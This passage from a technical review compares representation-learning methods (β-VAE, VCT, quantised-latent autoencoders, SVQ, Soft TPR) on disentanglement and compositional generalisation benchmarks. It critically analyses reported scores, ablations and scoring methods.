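For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained the β-VAE and β-TCVAE with ten-number codes. β-TCVAE applies its β only to the total correlation. Raising β usually raised the disentanglement scores, but it lowered the readout's performance on new combinations. That performance was usually best at β = 0, which removes the disentangling pressure. On dSprites, four disentanglement scores, including DCI, were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with performance on new combinations. On MPI3D, only DCI had a weak positive correlation with it.

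The probable reason is that the penalty makes the encoder discard information, and a readout can't recover what the code no longer contains.

Xu and colleagues also fitted the readout to layers before and after the bottleneck, the narrow point that holds the code or message. These are the results on new combinations in dSprites.

| Layer given to the readout | β-VAE with β = 0: accuracy | β-VAE with β = 0: R² | Messages: accuracy | Messages: R² |
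|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bottleneck | 84.3% | 0.84 | 90.6% | 0.85 |
| The bottleneck itself | 71.0% | 0.63 | 38.8% | 0.10 |
| After the bottleneck | 97.9% | 0.74 | 99.9% | 0.98 |

(The paper defines its labels "pre" and "post" in two opposite ways. The table follows the discussion of the results, where "post" means after the bottleneck.)

In both models, the factors were hardest to read from the bottleneck. This is surprising for the β-VAE, because disentanglement is supposed to make the factors easy to read there. It is less surprising for the messages, since a linear model can't easily decode a sequence of arbitrary symbols. A more flexible decision-tree readout identified the factors in 96.9% of cases on the labelled images it was trained on, but in only 54.8% on new combinations.

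The representation that did best was therefore the continuous vector that the listener computed from the discrete symbols. On MPI3D, the message model also lost less of its performance than the β-VAE when the researchers halved the unlabelled training set to 5% of the images.

### Symbols or the network around them

One argument for crediting the symbols is that the listener gets all its information about an image through them. From the layers before the bottleneck to those after it, R² rose from 0.85 to 0.98 in the message model but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in the β-VAE. Passing the image through discrete symbols may make the networks drop details that vary from image to image and keep those that recur.

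The message model also differs from the β-VAE in architecture, using LSTMs in place of ordinary layers of similar total size. The LSTM builds the message one symbol at a time, each depending on the earlier ones, while the β-VAE produces its ten numbers at once. Isolating the effect of the symbols would require having the same speaker and listener exchange continuous vectors, and Xu and colleagues don't report such a control.

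Xu and colleagues' ablations, which remove one feature at a time, suggest that discreteness alone is not enough. Fixing the message length made generalisation somewhat worse. Always choosing the most probable symbol instead of sampling one at random made it much worse, although the messages were just as discrete. They note that the version with both changes closely resembles the VQ-VAE. Random sampling during training therefore accounts for a good part of the gain. Like other kinds of training noise, it might make the listener robust to small changes in the message. The benefit of a variable length is harder to explain, because the trained speakers almost always used the full length.

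The best results did not come from the most orderly languages either. Topographic similarity, which measures whether images with similar factor values get similar messages, was only weakly related to generalisation. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) found no correlation between how compositional a language was and how well it generalised, although new listeners learned more compositional languages more easily.

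Another result in Xu and colleagues' appendix affects how to interpret every score from this procedure. They tested the readouts on the labelled images, the other training images (which the encoder had seen but the readout had not), and the new combinations.

| Layer after the bottleneck | Labelled images | Other training images | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE with β = 0, accuracy | 100% | 98.7% | 97.9% |
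| β-VAE with β = 0, R² | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Messages, accuracy | 100% | 99.99% | 99.94% |
| Messages, R² | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Whether the encoder had already seen a combination made almost no difference, and the β-VAE's R² was slightly higher on the new ones. The large drop was between the labelled images and all the others. So the procedure mostly measures how much a simple readout can learn from a few labels, and barely tests how well the encoder handles new combinations.

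### The Visual Concept Tokeniser

The third format, one vector per factor, needs a way to keep the vectors separate without labels. In *Visual Concepts Tokenization*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed the Visual Concept Tokeniser (VCT), which does this mainly through its architecture.

A pretrained VQ-VAE first turns the image into 256 vectors, one for each patch. VCT then produces 20 more vectors, called concept tokens, with 256 numbers each. Each concept token starts from its own learned prototype, which is the same for every image, and collects information from the patches by cross-attention. Cross-attention compares the token with every patch, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and gives the token the weighted average of the patches. A token for floor colour could, for example, put most of its weight on patches that show the floor.

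In a standard Transformer, the tokens also exchange information with each other. VCT leaves out this step, so each token depends only on its own prototype and the image. The tokens interact later, in the decoder, which has to combine floor, wall and object to draw the picture.

This separation alone doesn't stop two tokens from both encoding floor colour. VCT therefore adds a disentangling loss, computed in four steps in the 2022 paper.

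1. Encode two images, choose a token at random, say the second, and replace it in the first image's code with the second image's version.
2. Decode both the original code and the altered code into images.
3. Encode these two images again and measure how far each token has moved between them.
4. Treat the distances as a guess at which token was swapped, and penalise the tokeniser if the guess is wrong or uncertain.

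With three tokens, distances of 0.2, 3.1 and 0.4 give the correct token a probability of 0.89 and a loss of 0.12. Distances of 2.0, 3.1 and 2.5 give it a probability of only 0.53 and a loss of 0.63, because changing one token also moved the others. The loss updates only the tokeniser, so the model can't lower it by drawing worse images.

The scores below are for Shapes3D. The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much more the most informative dimension reveals about each factor than the next best dimension does.

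| Version of VCT | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Full model with a pretrained VQ-VAE | 0.884 | 0.525 |
| Pretrained ordinary autoencoder in place of the VQ-VAE | 0.849 | 0.560 |
| No disentangling loss | 0.731 | 0.286 |
| Exchange between concept tokens allowed | 0.008 | 0.000 |

Keeping the tokens apart was essential, while the disentangling loss helped but was not. Replacing the discrete first stage with an ordinary autoencoder made little difference, slightly lowering DCI and slightly raising MIG. VCT's concept tokens are continuous, so it tests layout rather than discreteness.

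The model didn't always find the right parts. Swapping tokens between images showed that six of the 20 tokens had an effect on Shapes3D, one for each factor. On MPI3D only four did, according to the paper's supplement, and they controlled object colour, background colour, and the position and angle of the arm. Object shape, object size and camera height had no token of their own, although 16 tokens were left over.

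### Turning scalar models into vector models

Yang and colleagues (2023) compared VCT with three models that use one number per factor: FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and SAE. SAE has no disentangling penalty. Its decoder builds the image in stages, and each number in the code adjusts the image at a different stage. The researchers also made vector versions of these three models and a scalar version of VCT, in which a small network reduces each token to one number. They ran each model 15 times on each dataset, with three random splits and five random starts.

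For the two VAEs, the encoder outputs D means for each factor instead of one, and a single variance that all D numbers share. The usual penalty becomes

½ Σᵢ ( (1/D) Σⱼ μᵢⱼ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1 )

where i is the factor and j the position inside its block. The results follow, with the scalar version first and the vector version second in each cell.

| Model and dataset | R² | Accuracy | DCI | FactorVAE score |
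|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE, Shapes3D | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.39 → 0.96 | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.83 → 0.93 |
| β-TCVAE, Shapes3D | 0.45 → 0.87 | 0.47 → 0.98 | 0.65 → 0.31 | 0.83 → 0.82 |
| SAE, Shapes3D | 0.72 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.87 → 0.63 | 0.98 → 0.89 |
| VCT, Shapes3D | 0.56 → 0.91 | 0.58 → 0.80 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.95 → 0.98 |
| FactorVAE, MPI3D | 0.30 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.71 | 0.21 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.38 |
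| β-TCVAE, MPI3D | 0.32 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.78 | 0.27 → 0.11 | 0.44 → 0.42 |
| SAE, MPI3D | 0.55 → 0.87 | 0.77 → 0.88 | 0.47 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.62 |
| VCT, MPI3D | 0.39 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.47 → 0.48 | 0.72 → 0.70 |

Vectors scored higher in all 16 comparisons of R² and accuracy. With VCT's tokens at their original size of 256 numbers, its R² rose further, to 0.99 on Shapes3D and 0.85 on MPI3D. Yang and colleagues conclude that vectors are "the key" to both disentanglement and compositional generalisation.

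The table doesn't support the part about disentanglement very well, because DCI fell in six of the eight comparisons, sometimes by more than half. The most disentangled model also didn't always generalise best. On MPI3D, the vector version of SAE had a lower DCI than the vector version of VCT (0.33 against 0.48) but a higher R² and accuracy.

### Width and information

In the main comparison, the scalar models had codes of ten numbers in total and the vector models had codes of ten blocks of D numbers each, so the vector codes could carry much more information.

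In one of two controls, Yang and colleagues widened the learned scalar codes by repeating each number or multiplying it by a random vector. The scores stayed exactly the same, so the extra positions don't inflate them. But a widened code still contains only the information in the original ten numbers, so the control can't show what information is missing from them.

The other control is more informative. They trained FactorVAE and VCT on Shapes3D with 1, 2, 32 and 64 numbers per factor, and a plain autoencoder that had the same total code width (10 to 640 numbers) but no separate blocks. Generalisation improved with width in all three models up to 32 numbers per factor, then fell slightly. The models with separate blocks had higher R² than the autoencoder but lower accuracy. Much of the gain therefore comes from the wider code, and separate blocks help with some factors and hurt with others.

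The changed penalty in the vector VAEs also lets more information through. The standard penalty sums over all D numbers in a block, but Yang and colleagues divide this sum by D to keep it comparable with the scalar model's penalty. With D = 64, each number is therefore penalised 1/64 as much. This has the same effect as lowering β, which Xu and colleagues had already found to improve results on this test. A fairer comparison would tune the penalty separately for scalars and vectors. The concern doesn't apply to SAE, which has no penalty and still gained from vectors, though it gained less than the VAEs on Shapes3D.

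The linear readout may exaggerate the difference too. Linear regression on a single number can only scale and shift it. If an encoder gives floor colour its own number but puts the ten colours in a different order from the labels, the regression fails, even though each colour has a distinct value and no other factor interferes. With 64 numbers, some weighted sum is much more likely to rise steadily with the factor. A scalar model can therefore score lower because of how it orders values, which is unrelated to how it combines factors.

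Scalars aren't inherently too small. Yang and colleagues built artificial codes from the true factor values and scored them in the same way.

| Artificial code with one number per factor | R² | Accuracy | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factor values | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same, but rescaled differently for test images | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| The same, but mixed together by a random invertible matrix | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
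| Both changes | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

A representation with one number per factor scores nearly perfectly if each number gives the correct value of its factor. Mixing the factors across the numbers removes this one-to-one layout but barely lowers the scores, because the readout can undo the mixing. Even a perfectly disentangled code generalises poorly if its numbers correspond to different factor values on new images. Montero and colleagues found this problem in their encoders, which put unseen combinations of factors in the wrong place in the latent space.

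Vectors also can't repair a decoder that mixes factors after receiving them, as the decoders of Liang and colleagues did with either format.

### Scoring vectors with tools for single numbers

β-TCVAE's DCI may have fallen because the vector model mixed its factors more, or because of the way researchers score vectors. The FactorVAE and DCI scores are still widely used, for example in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026), but they rate each number in a vector separately and don't treat a block of numbers as a unit.

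Du, Li and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Unsupervised Learning of Compositional Energy Concepts* with COMET, a model that represents each part of an image by a vector of 64 numbers. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces a long code with the few weighted sums that vary most across the dataset, and scored those sums as an ordinary scalar code. Yang and colleagues did the same in both of their studies.

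PCA can distort the score in two ways. It finds the directions of greatest variation regardless of which factors produce them, so when it runs on a whole code, one weighted sum can combine numbers from the floor's block and the wall's block, even if the model separated the two perfectly. It can also discard information within a block. If a model arranges ten hues in a circle, which takes two numbers, a single weighted sum projects the circle onto a line, where hues from opposite sides of the circle land on the same spot.

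Sun and colleagues use a different method for Soft TPR, whose code has no blocks. For each role, they find the nearest entry in the list of fillers and record its position, say 17 for magenta. This gives one whole number per role, which works with the standard scores. The rounding removes any small traces that one factor leaves in another's filler, whereas PCA leaves them in the code. Disentanglement scores for Soft TPR and VCT are therefore not directly comparable.

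*Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) instead estimates the direction in the code that corresponds to each factor and computes versions of the FactorVAE score and MIG along those directions. A code that separates its factors cleanly is then not penalised for storing them at an angle to the axes.

The two scores in the 2023 study also diverge. On Shapes3D, β-TCVAE's DCI halved while its FactorVAE score fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Both scores measure modularity, a classification that *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) shares, so the gap might come from how they measure it. One clean dimension per factor is enough for a high FactorVAE score, while every mixed dimension that the predictor relies on lowers DCI.

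Some of the mixing was probably real. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to their approximation of the total correlation, which they average over positions:

(1/D) Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ ∏ᵢ q(zᵢⱼ))

Here zⱼ contains the j-th number of every block. With two blocks of two numbers, (a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂), the formula penalises dependence between a₁ and b₁ and between a₂ and b₂, but not between a₁ and b₂. The model could therefore store floor colour in both a₁ and b₂ without penalty. One could measure how much of the drop comes from this gap and how much from PCA by adding up the importance of all the numbers in each block before computing DCI. This would treat the block as the unit and make PCA unnecessary.

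## Autoencoders with quantised codes

The comparisons of messages and vectors don't isolate the effect of discreteness, because the models also differed in architecture or in the size of their codes. A cleaner test is to add a rounding step to an ordinary autoencoder while keeping its networks and its layout of one number per position. Hsu and colleagues ran this test in 2023 with latent quantisation, and their results are the strongest evidence that discreteness itself helps a model separate factors.

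### Rounding to a grid

Their model, the quantised-latent autoencoder or QLAE, processes an image in four steps.

1. The encoder turns the image into a short list of real numbers, called latents.
2. Each latent has its own codebook of ten numbers. They start out evenly spaced between −0.5 and 0.5, and training adjusts them.
3. The model replaces each latent with the nearest number in its codebook.
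4. The decoder reconstructs the image from the rounded numbers.

Training uses the straight-through estimator and the two codebook losses of the VQ-VAE, with each loss weighted by only 0.01. It also uses unusually strong weight decay, which shrinks the networks' weights and so favours simple functions.

Suppose a model has two latents, each with its own codebook containing −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If the encoder outputs (0.31, −0.07), the model rounds this to (0.25, 0). The 25 possible codes form a 5 × 5 grid, but the codebooks store only ten numbers. If training moves the 0.25 in the first codebook to 0.3, all five codes that use this value move with it.

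Ordinary vector quantisation can also make 25 codes from ten stored numbers. The encoder outputs two pairs of numbers, and the model replaces each pair with the nearest of five shared vectors. But the same vector might stand for a magenta floor in the first position and a large object in the second, so adjusting it to encode the floor better also changes how the model encodes size. The vectors have no natural order either, whereas the numbers in a QLAE codebook lie on a line, so a value between two of them can be meaningful.

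A model could instead store a separate vector for each of the 25 combinations. Changing one vector would then affect only the images whose encodings round to it, and a magenta floor under a small object would share no part of its code with a magenta floor under a large one.

### Why a grid might separate the factors

Hsu and colleagues start by observing that the images come from a grid of combinations, in which every floor colour can occur with every object shape. A model with few values per latent has to reuse each value in many codes. The decoder's task is simplest if a value means the same thing in every code, and weight decay favours the simplest solution.

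Rounding also rules out some of the mixed codes behind Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result. Suppose two factors, a and b, each take the whole-number values 0 to 4. A continuous code could store a + b and a − b instead of a and b, but the sum and difference each take nine values, too many for a codebook with five entries.

Other mixed codes do fit. The code (a, (a + b) mod 5), where "mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5, needs only five values per latent and still identifies every combination. Its second number depends on both factors, so the code isn't disentangled. Only the preference for simple functions makes the model less likely to learn this code, because the decoder would have to undo the remainder. On Shapes3D, QLAE has twelve latents with ten values each, which allows a trillion codes for 480,000 images. Rounding alone is therefore far from enough to force a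 disentangled code.

### QLAE's scores

Hsu and colleagues used Shapes3D, a version of MPI3D with 460,800 photographs, and two computer-generated datasets. Falcor3D shows one scene under different lighting and from different camera positions, and Isaac3D shows a robot arm holding objects. They trained every model on the whole dataset and scored it on 10,000 images from the same dataset, so they did not test the models on new combinations.

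Their InfoMEC scores use the fraction of the uncertainty about a factor that disappears once a latent is known. If a latent removes 80% of the uncertainty about floor colour and 20% of the uncertainty about wall colour, floor colour's share of the sum of these fractions is 0.8. Modularity rescales this share so that an even spread over all factors scores 0, then averages over the latents. With six factors, the rescaled share is 0.76. Compactness does the same for each factor across the latents.

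The table gives averages over the four datasets. BioAE is an autoencoder with penalties inspired by the energy use of the brain.

| Model | Values in the code | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Continuous | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| β-VAE | Continuous | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| β-TCVAE | Continuous | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
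| BioAE | Continuous | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| VQ-VAE | Discrete vectors | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| QLAE | Discrete numbers | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The comparison between QLAE and the plain autoencoder is the most informative because both have one number per latent and the same networks, and Hsu and colleagues tuned the weight decay of both. Rounding nearly doubled modularity and raised the DCI score almost fivefold. It also raised the modularity of InfoWGAN-GP, an image generator, from 0.50 to 0.63.

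The VQ-VAE's codes were also discrete, but they were no more modular than those of the continuous β-VAE. Its codebook had 512 vectors of 64 numbers, so each position could carry nine bits, compared with about 3.3 in QLAE. With strong weight decay, its modularity came closer to QLAE's, but Hsu and colleagues scored only which codebook entry it chose, not the vectors its decoder received.

QLAE's average modularity fell from 0.76 to 0.68 when all latents shared one codebook, and to 0.63 without strong weight decay. On Shapes3D, sharing the codebook did not lower modularity (0.96, against 0.95 with separate codebooks).

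Hsu and colleagues estimated modularity by counting for discrete codes but had to use a nearest-neighbour method for continuous ones, which weakens the comparison. QLAE also does better on the DCI score, which doesn't depend on that difference. Hsu and colleagues raise a more serious worry, that the method may suit the benchmarks too well, since the factors in these datasets are discrete and the images almost free of noise. They also say they don't understand why QLAE works as well as it does.

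A high disentanglement score doesn't establish that a model generalises compositionally. Exact factor values did not help on the squares that Montero and colleagues held out, and running QLAE on the same squares would show whether a learned grid does.

### How coarse the rounding is

*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) simplified the rounding and added two penalties. The model squeezes each latent into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function and rounds it to one of 12 evenly spaced values. With five values instead, a latent of 0.6 would become 0.54 and then round to 0.5. Because the values are fixed, the model needs neither of the codebook losses.

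One penalty pushes the latents towards independence, as in FactorVAE. The other discourages the decoder from letting one latent change the effect of another. Turning a cube into a sphere, for example, should change the picture in much the same way wherever the robot arm is. This second penalty targets the kind of mixing that Liang and colleagues found in their image generators.

| Model, average over four datasets | Modularity | DCI disentanglement |
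|---|---|---|
| Tripod | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Tripod without the independence penalty | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Tripod without the decoder penalty | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Tripod with 144 values per latent instead of 12 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| QLAE | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In *Tripod*'s experiments, rounding to 144 values per latent instead of 12 did more damage than removing either penalty, though the penalties weren't retuned for 144 values, which may have exaggerated the drop. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the VQ-VAE's codebook as a discrete bottleneck with finite capacity. Finer rounding keeps a code discrete but lets it carry more information, so much of the benefit of rounding seems to come from limiting the information. The β-VAE also limits information, by adding noise, but it separated the factors less well.

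In *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024) returned to a learned codebook but shared it among all the latents. They argue that separate codebooks of equal size are wasteful, because a factor with four values needs fewer entries than one with forty. Their basic model, QVAE, has a codebook of 64 single numbers. It picks an entry by Gumbel-softmax sampling, with nearer entries more likely. FactorQVAE adds FactorVAE's penalty on total correlation.

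They compared these models with continuous ones with the same network architecture. Each cell of the next table lists the continuous model first and the discrete model second.

| Models and dataset | DCI disentanglement | Modularity | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE → QVAE, Shapes3D | 0.56 → 0.73 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.75 → 0.38 |
| FactorVAE → FactorQVAE, Shapes3D | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.61 → 0.84 | 0.86 → 0.52 |
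| β-VAE → QVAE, Isaac3D | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.53 → 0.34 |
| FactorVAE → FactorQVAE, Isaac3D | 0.51 → 0.59 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.62 → 0.45 |
| β-VAE → QVAE, MPI3D | 0.36 → 0.34 | 0.39 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.27 |
| FactorVAE → FactorQVAE, MPI3D | 0.20 → 0.46 | 0.40 → 0.33 | 0.32 → 0.36 |

The discrete models separated the factors better on the two computer-generated datasets, although they usually spread each factor over more latents. They also reconstructed the images more accurately in all six comparisons. On the MPI3D photographs, the discrete models had lower modularity in both comparisons, and Baykal and colleagues conclude that no model reached an acceptable level of disentanglement on that dataset. Even on Shapes3D, where FactorQVAE did well, varying the latents for floor colour never produced an orange floor.

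Their test of scalar against vector quantisation used Shapes3D and varied only the codebook.

| Codebook | Modularity, QVAE | Modularity, FactorQVAE | Reconstruction error (× 10⁻⁴), FactorQVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 single numbers | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.1 |
| 64 single numbers | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| 128 single numbers | 0.51 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 64 vectors of 8 numbers | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 64 vectors of 16 numbers | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.4 |

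Vectors gave slightly better reconstructions but much lower modularity. Baykal and colleagues had expected this, because a code made of longer vectors has a higher capacity, which training may use to improve reconstruction while reducing disentanglement. They call the effect of the number of entries slight, which is true of the DCI scores. But going from 64 to 128 numbers lowered modularity about as much as switching to vectors did for QVAE, which fits the *Tripod* result on finer rounding.

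These results are the opposite of those of Yang and colleagues, whose vector codes outperformed scalar codes on new combinations. However, Baykal and colleagues measured only disentanglement.

The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Three papers report QLAE's modularity on the same datasets:

| Dataset | Hsu and colleagues, 2023 | Hsu and colleagues, 2024 | Baykal and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
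| Shapes3D | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| MPI3D | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The networks differed between the papers. Baykal and colleagues also gave QLAE sixteen values per codebook and listed no weight decay among its settings, although the 2023 study had found weight decay essential. Results differ between papers by as much as they do between many of the methods, so only comparisons within one paper mean much.

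### Codebooks for the properties of objects

All of these datasets show one object at a time. *Object-Centric Semantic Vector Quantization* (Wu, Lee and Ahn, 2023) extended discrete codes to scenes with several objects. Its model, SVQ, starts from Slot Attention, which gives each object its own vector. Rounding each vector to a single codebook entry would require a separate entry for every combination of properties. Five colours and five shapes would need 25 entries, and each new property would multiply that number.

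SVQ cuts each object's vector into blocks and gives each block its own codebook, so five colours and five shapes need only ten entries. All objects share these codebooks, which encourages each block to specialise in one property. A red cube and a red sphere can then have exactly the same vector in their colour block.

Wu and colleagues tested whether this helps a second network that learns from the frozen codes. One task showed four objects and asked which one had a property that none of the others had. The second network trained on scenes with nine shapes and four colours, and the test used three other shapes and three other colours. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

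| Code given to the second network | Accuracy on new shapes and colours |
|---|---|
| SVQ, codebook vectors | 99.1% |
| SysBinder, a similar model with continuous blocks | 67.6% |
| SVQ, only the numbers of the chosen entries | 46.8% |
| dVAE, discrete codes for image patches | 26.7% |
| VQ-VAE, only the numbers of the chosen entries | 24.0% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that fixed codebook vectors make objects easier to compare. In a continuous code, two red objects have slightly different vectors, and the second network may learn to rely on these accidental differences. Say Eren and colleagues' solver also did best with discrete codes when it had to judge whether two objects were the same, which fits this explanation.

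The third row of the table shows a limit of pure symbols. If the codebook contains two entries for blue, their vectors may be close together, but their entry numbers, say 17 and 42, don't show that they mean the same colour. SVQ's best result therefore relied on discrete codes that still had a geometry.

The other task tested new combinations of properties. Each shape, colour and material had a number, and the second network had to add up the highest number for each property in a scene. Wu and colleagues kept 50 combinations out of its training.

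| Code | Familiar objects | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| SVQ, codebook vectors | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| SysBinder, continuous | 79.6% | 70.1% |
| VQ-VAE, codebook vectors | 23.7% | 18.8% |

Discrete and continuous codes did about equally well on new combinations, and both did far better than codes for image patches. Dividing the scene into objects and properties mattered much more here than rounding the codes. The test covered only the second network, because SVQ and SysBinder had already trained on every combination.

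### Short descriptions

An older intuition about symbols is that they make it possible to describe many things with few parts. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, turn this into a definition. They imagine the shortest computer program that could write out a model's codes for a whole dataset, and assume that it has a particular form. The program stores a string of discrete symbols, which they call a sentence, for each image. It has a function that turns each sentence into a vector, and it stores corrections wherever the vector doesn't match the real code exactly. Compositionality is then

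C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

where Z is the set of codes, W is the set of sentences and K is the length of the shortest program. K(Z) counts everything. K(Z|W) leaves out the cost of the sentences and counts only the function and the corrections.

A function that stores an unrelated vector for each image in Shapes3D needs 480,000 entries, but one that stores a vector for each factor value and joins them needs only 57. This smaller function reduces the denominator of the score, so the score rises.

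Suppose the sentences take 800 bits, the function 100 and the corrections 100. The score is 1,000/200 = 5. If the codes vary smoothly, no finite list of symbols can describe them exactly, so they need more correction. If the corrections grow to 1,900 bits, the score falls to 2,800/2,000 = 1.4. Elmoznino and colleagues say that continuous codes get low scores. But the low scores result from the decision to build sentences out of discrete symbols, so they aren't evidence that continuous codes generalise badly. The paper notes that one could define a version of the score with continuous parts.

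The definition also gives separate slots almost no advantage, though it does favour discrete parts. A function that adds up one vector per symbol is about as short as one that concatenates them, so a superposed code made from discrete parts can score as high as a concatenated one.

Discrete representations can still score low. Elmoznino and colleagues trained pairs of networks to communicate about objects with discrete messages. After ordinary training, the messages scored 1, the lowest possible, meaning they mapped to objects arbitrarily. The score rose when the researchers periodically reset the networks and taught them the previous generation's language, a procedure that favours easily learned languages.

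The exact score is impossible to compute in general. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated it for artificial codes whose structure they knew, and estimated it for languages with given sentences. They leave its relation to compositional generalisation to future work.

### What unlabelled images can determine

Discrete values also have a theoretical advantage. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) proves that, despite the impossibility result, unlabelled images can determine coarse versions of the factors if the factors' distribution has jumps.

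Suppose that objects become abruptly rarer above a certain size, wherever they are in the image. A smooth, reversible mixing of size and position can bend or tilt the line where this drop occurs, but can't remove it. A model can therefore look for a code in which all such lines run parallel to the axes. That code shows which side of the drop an image is on, but not the object's exact size. This approach doesn't require the factors to be independent, whereas many older theories do.

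Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) turned the theory into a penalty called Cliff in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*. Cliff encourages the distribution of each latent to have sharp jumps whose positions don't depend on the values of the other latents. Adding it to a β-VAE on Shapes3D raised the DCI disentanglement score from 0.70 to 0.80. The researchers measured only disentanglement and left tests on later tasks to future work. Because Cliff's latents are continuous, the theory better supports trusting a code's coarse categories than it supports rounding the code during training.

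### Problems with rounding

Rounding removes an encoder's small errors, so later layers receive exactly the values they received in training. A larger error gets rounded to the wrong value, so rounding helps only when the encoder's output is already close to the correct value.

Quantisation blocks gradients, and the approximations that replace them can make training unstable. Baykal and colleagues found that models with vector codebooks were more sensitive to penalty strength than models with scalar codebooks. QLAE could use weak codebook losses because its single-number codes drifted from their codebooks less than long vectors do.

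Some entries in a learned codebook can also go unused. An entry moves only when encoder outputs round to it, so one that starts far from all of them may never be chosen. SVQ counts how often each entry is used and moves rarely used ones next to a current encoder output. *VAEVQ* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the uneven codes of plain autoencoders, and uses more of the codebook by rounding samples from the smoother code of a VAE instead. Fixed values, as in *Tripod*, avoid the problem of entries that stop learning.

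*CODA* (2025) addresses a related weakness of codebooks, whose entries cover only scattered points of a continuous space. It uses residual quantisation, in which a model picks the entry nearest to a vector, subtracts it, and repeats the process on the remainder. The sum of the chosen entries approximates the original vector much more closely than a single entry does. However, these entries are successive corrections and need not correspond to colour or shape.

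The hardest objection to quantised codes is that some factors, such as rotation, are continuous. If a latent has ten evenly spaced values covering a full turn, each value stands for 36 degrees, and rounding can be wrong by up to 18. Two such latents together provide 100 values and reduce the largest error to 1.8 degrees, but then neither latent alone represents the rotation. QLAE does something like this for factors with up to 40 values.

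Wu and colleagues say their discrete codes are poorly suited to position and pose. Baykal and colleagues suspect that current models do badly on MPI3D partly because the models are built on the assumption that codes must be either fully continuous or fully discrete. Both groups suggest mixing continuous and discrete values. This may help a model describe rotation and shape together, but CascadeVAE, which already mixed them, still failed to put a familiar square in a new position.

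## The Soft Tensor Product Representation

The Soft Tensor Product Representation (Soft TPR) mixes continuous and discrete values. Its encoder outputs a continuous vector, which training keeps close to a tensor product built from a finite codebook. Sun and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2024 as an alternative to codes that give each factor its own slot.

The conference page has the original title, *Soft Tensor Product Representations for Fully Continuous, Compositional Visual Representations*. The final version's title replaces "fully continuous" with "fully distributed, flexible", but its tables still use the older term.

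### Gradients, expressiveness and noise

Sun and colleagues give three arguments against slots and illustrate them with a purple square. In their slotted code, purple is (1, 0) and square is (2, 3), so the whole code is (1, 0, 2, 3). For the tensor product they use different vectors. Binding purple to the colour role gives (1, 1, 2, 2), binding square to the shape role gives (2, 3, 2, 3), and the sum is (3, 4, 4, 5). (The paper prints the sum as (3, 4, 3, 4), which is a slip.)

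A gradient update that corrects only the shape changes only the last two numbers of the slotted code. If the next update corrects only the colour, it changes only the first two. Sun and colleagues think this switching could make learning unstable. They expect smoother learning from a superposed code, where every update can change every number.

However, changing every number doesn't by itself give every factor useful feedback. Take the code S = F Rᵀ, with the fillers in F and the roles in R, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to S. One training step of size η turns S into S − ηG. If the roles are perpendicular vectors of length one, unbinding the new code gives

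(S − ηG)R = F − ηGR

and GR is exactly the gradient that the fillers would have received in separate slots. The step therefore moves each filler just as far as it would in a slotted code.

The roles in the purple-square example, (1, 2) for colour and (1, 1) for shape, aren't perpendicular. A step that corrects the shape by moving its filler five units therefore also moves the colour filler three units the opposite way. The colour moves only because the roles overlap, whatever the image shows, so this looks more like interference than coordination.

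The equation applies to plain gradient steps on the code. But Sun and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, so their two layouts can learn differently. The theory doesn't predict which will learn better.

The expressiveness argument is that a slot uses only part of the code. The square gets two of the four numbers in the slotted code and all four in the tensor product, but spreading a filler over more numbers doesn't add to its capacity. Sun and colleagues also write that a tensor product with dense roles, which have few zeros, can't be reduced to a concatenation. This is true if you compare the codes number by number. But when the roles are perpendicular and have length one, a rotation turns one code into the other, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this applies to their own model.

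The noise argument for superposed codes is that they spread an error in one number across several factors, while in a slotted code the error affects only one factor. But independent noise of equal strength on every number harms both codes equally if the roles are perpendicular unit vectors. For example, if a role is (0.6, 0.8), noise of variance σ² on each number produces noise of variance 0.36σ² + 0.64σ² = σ² in the recovered filler, the same as in a slotted code.

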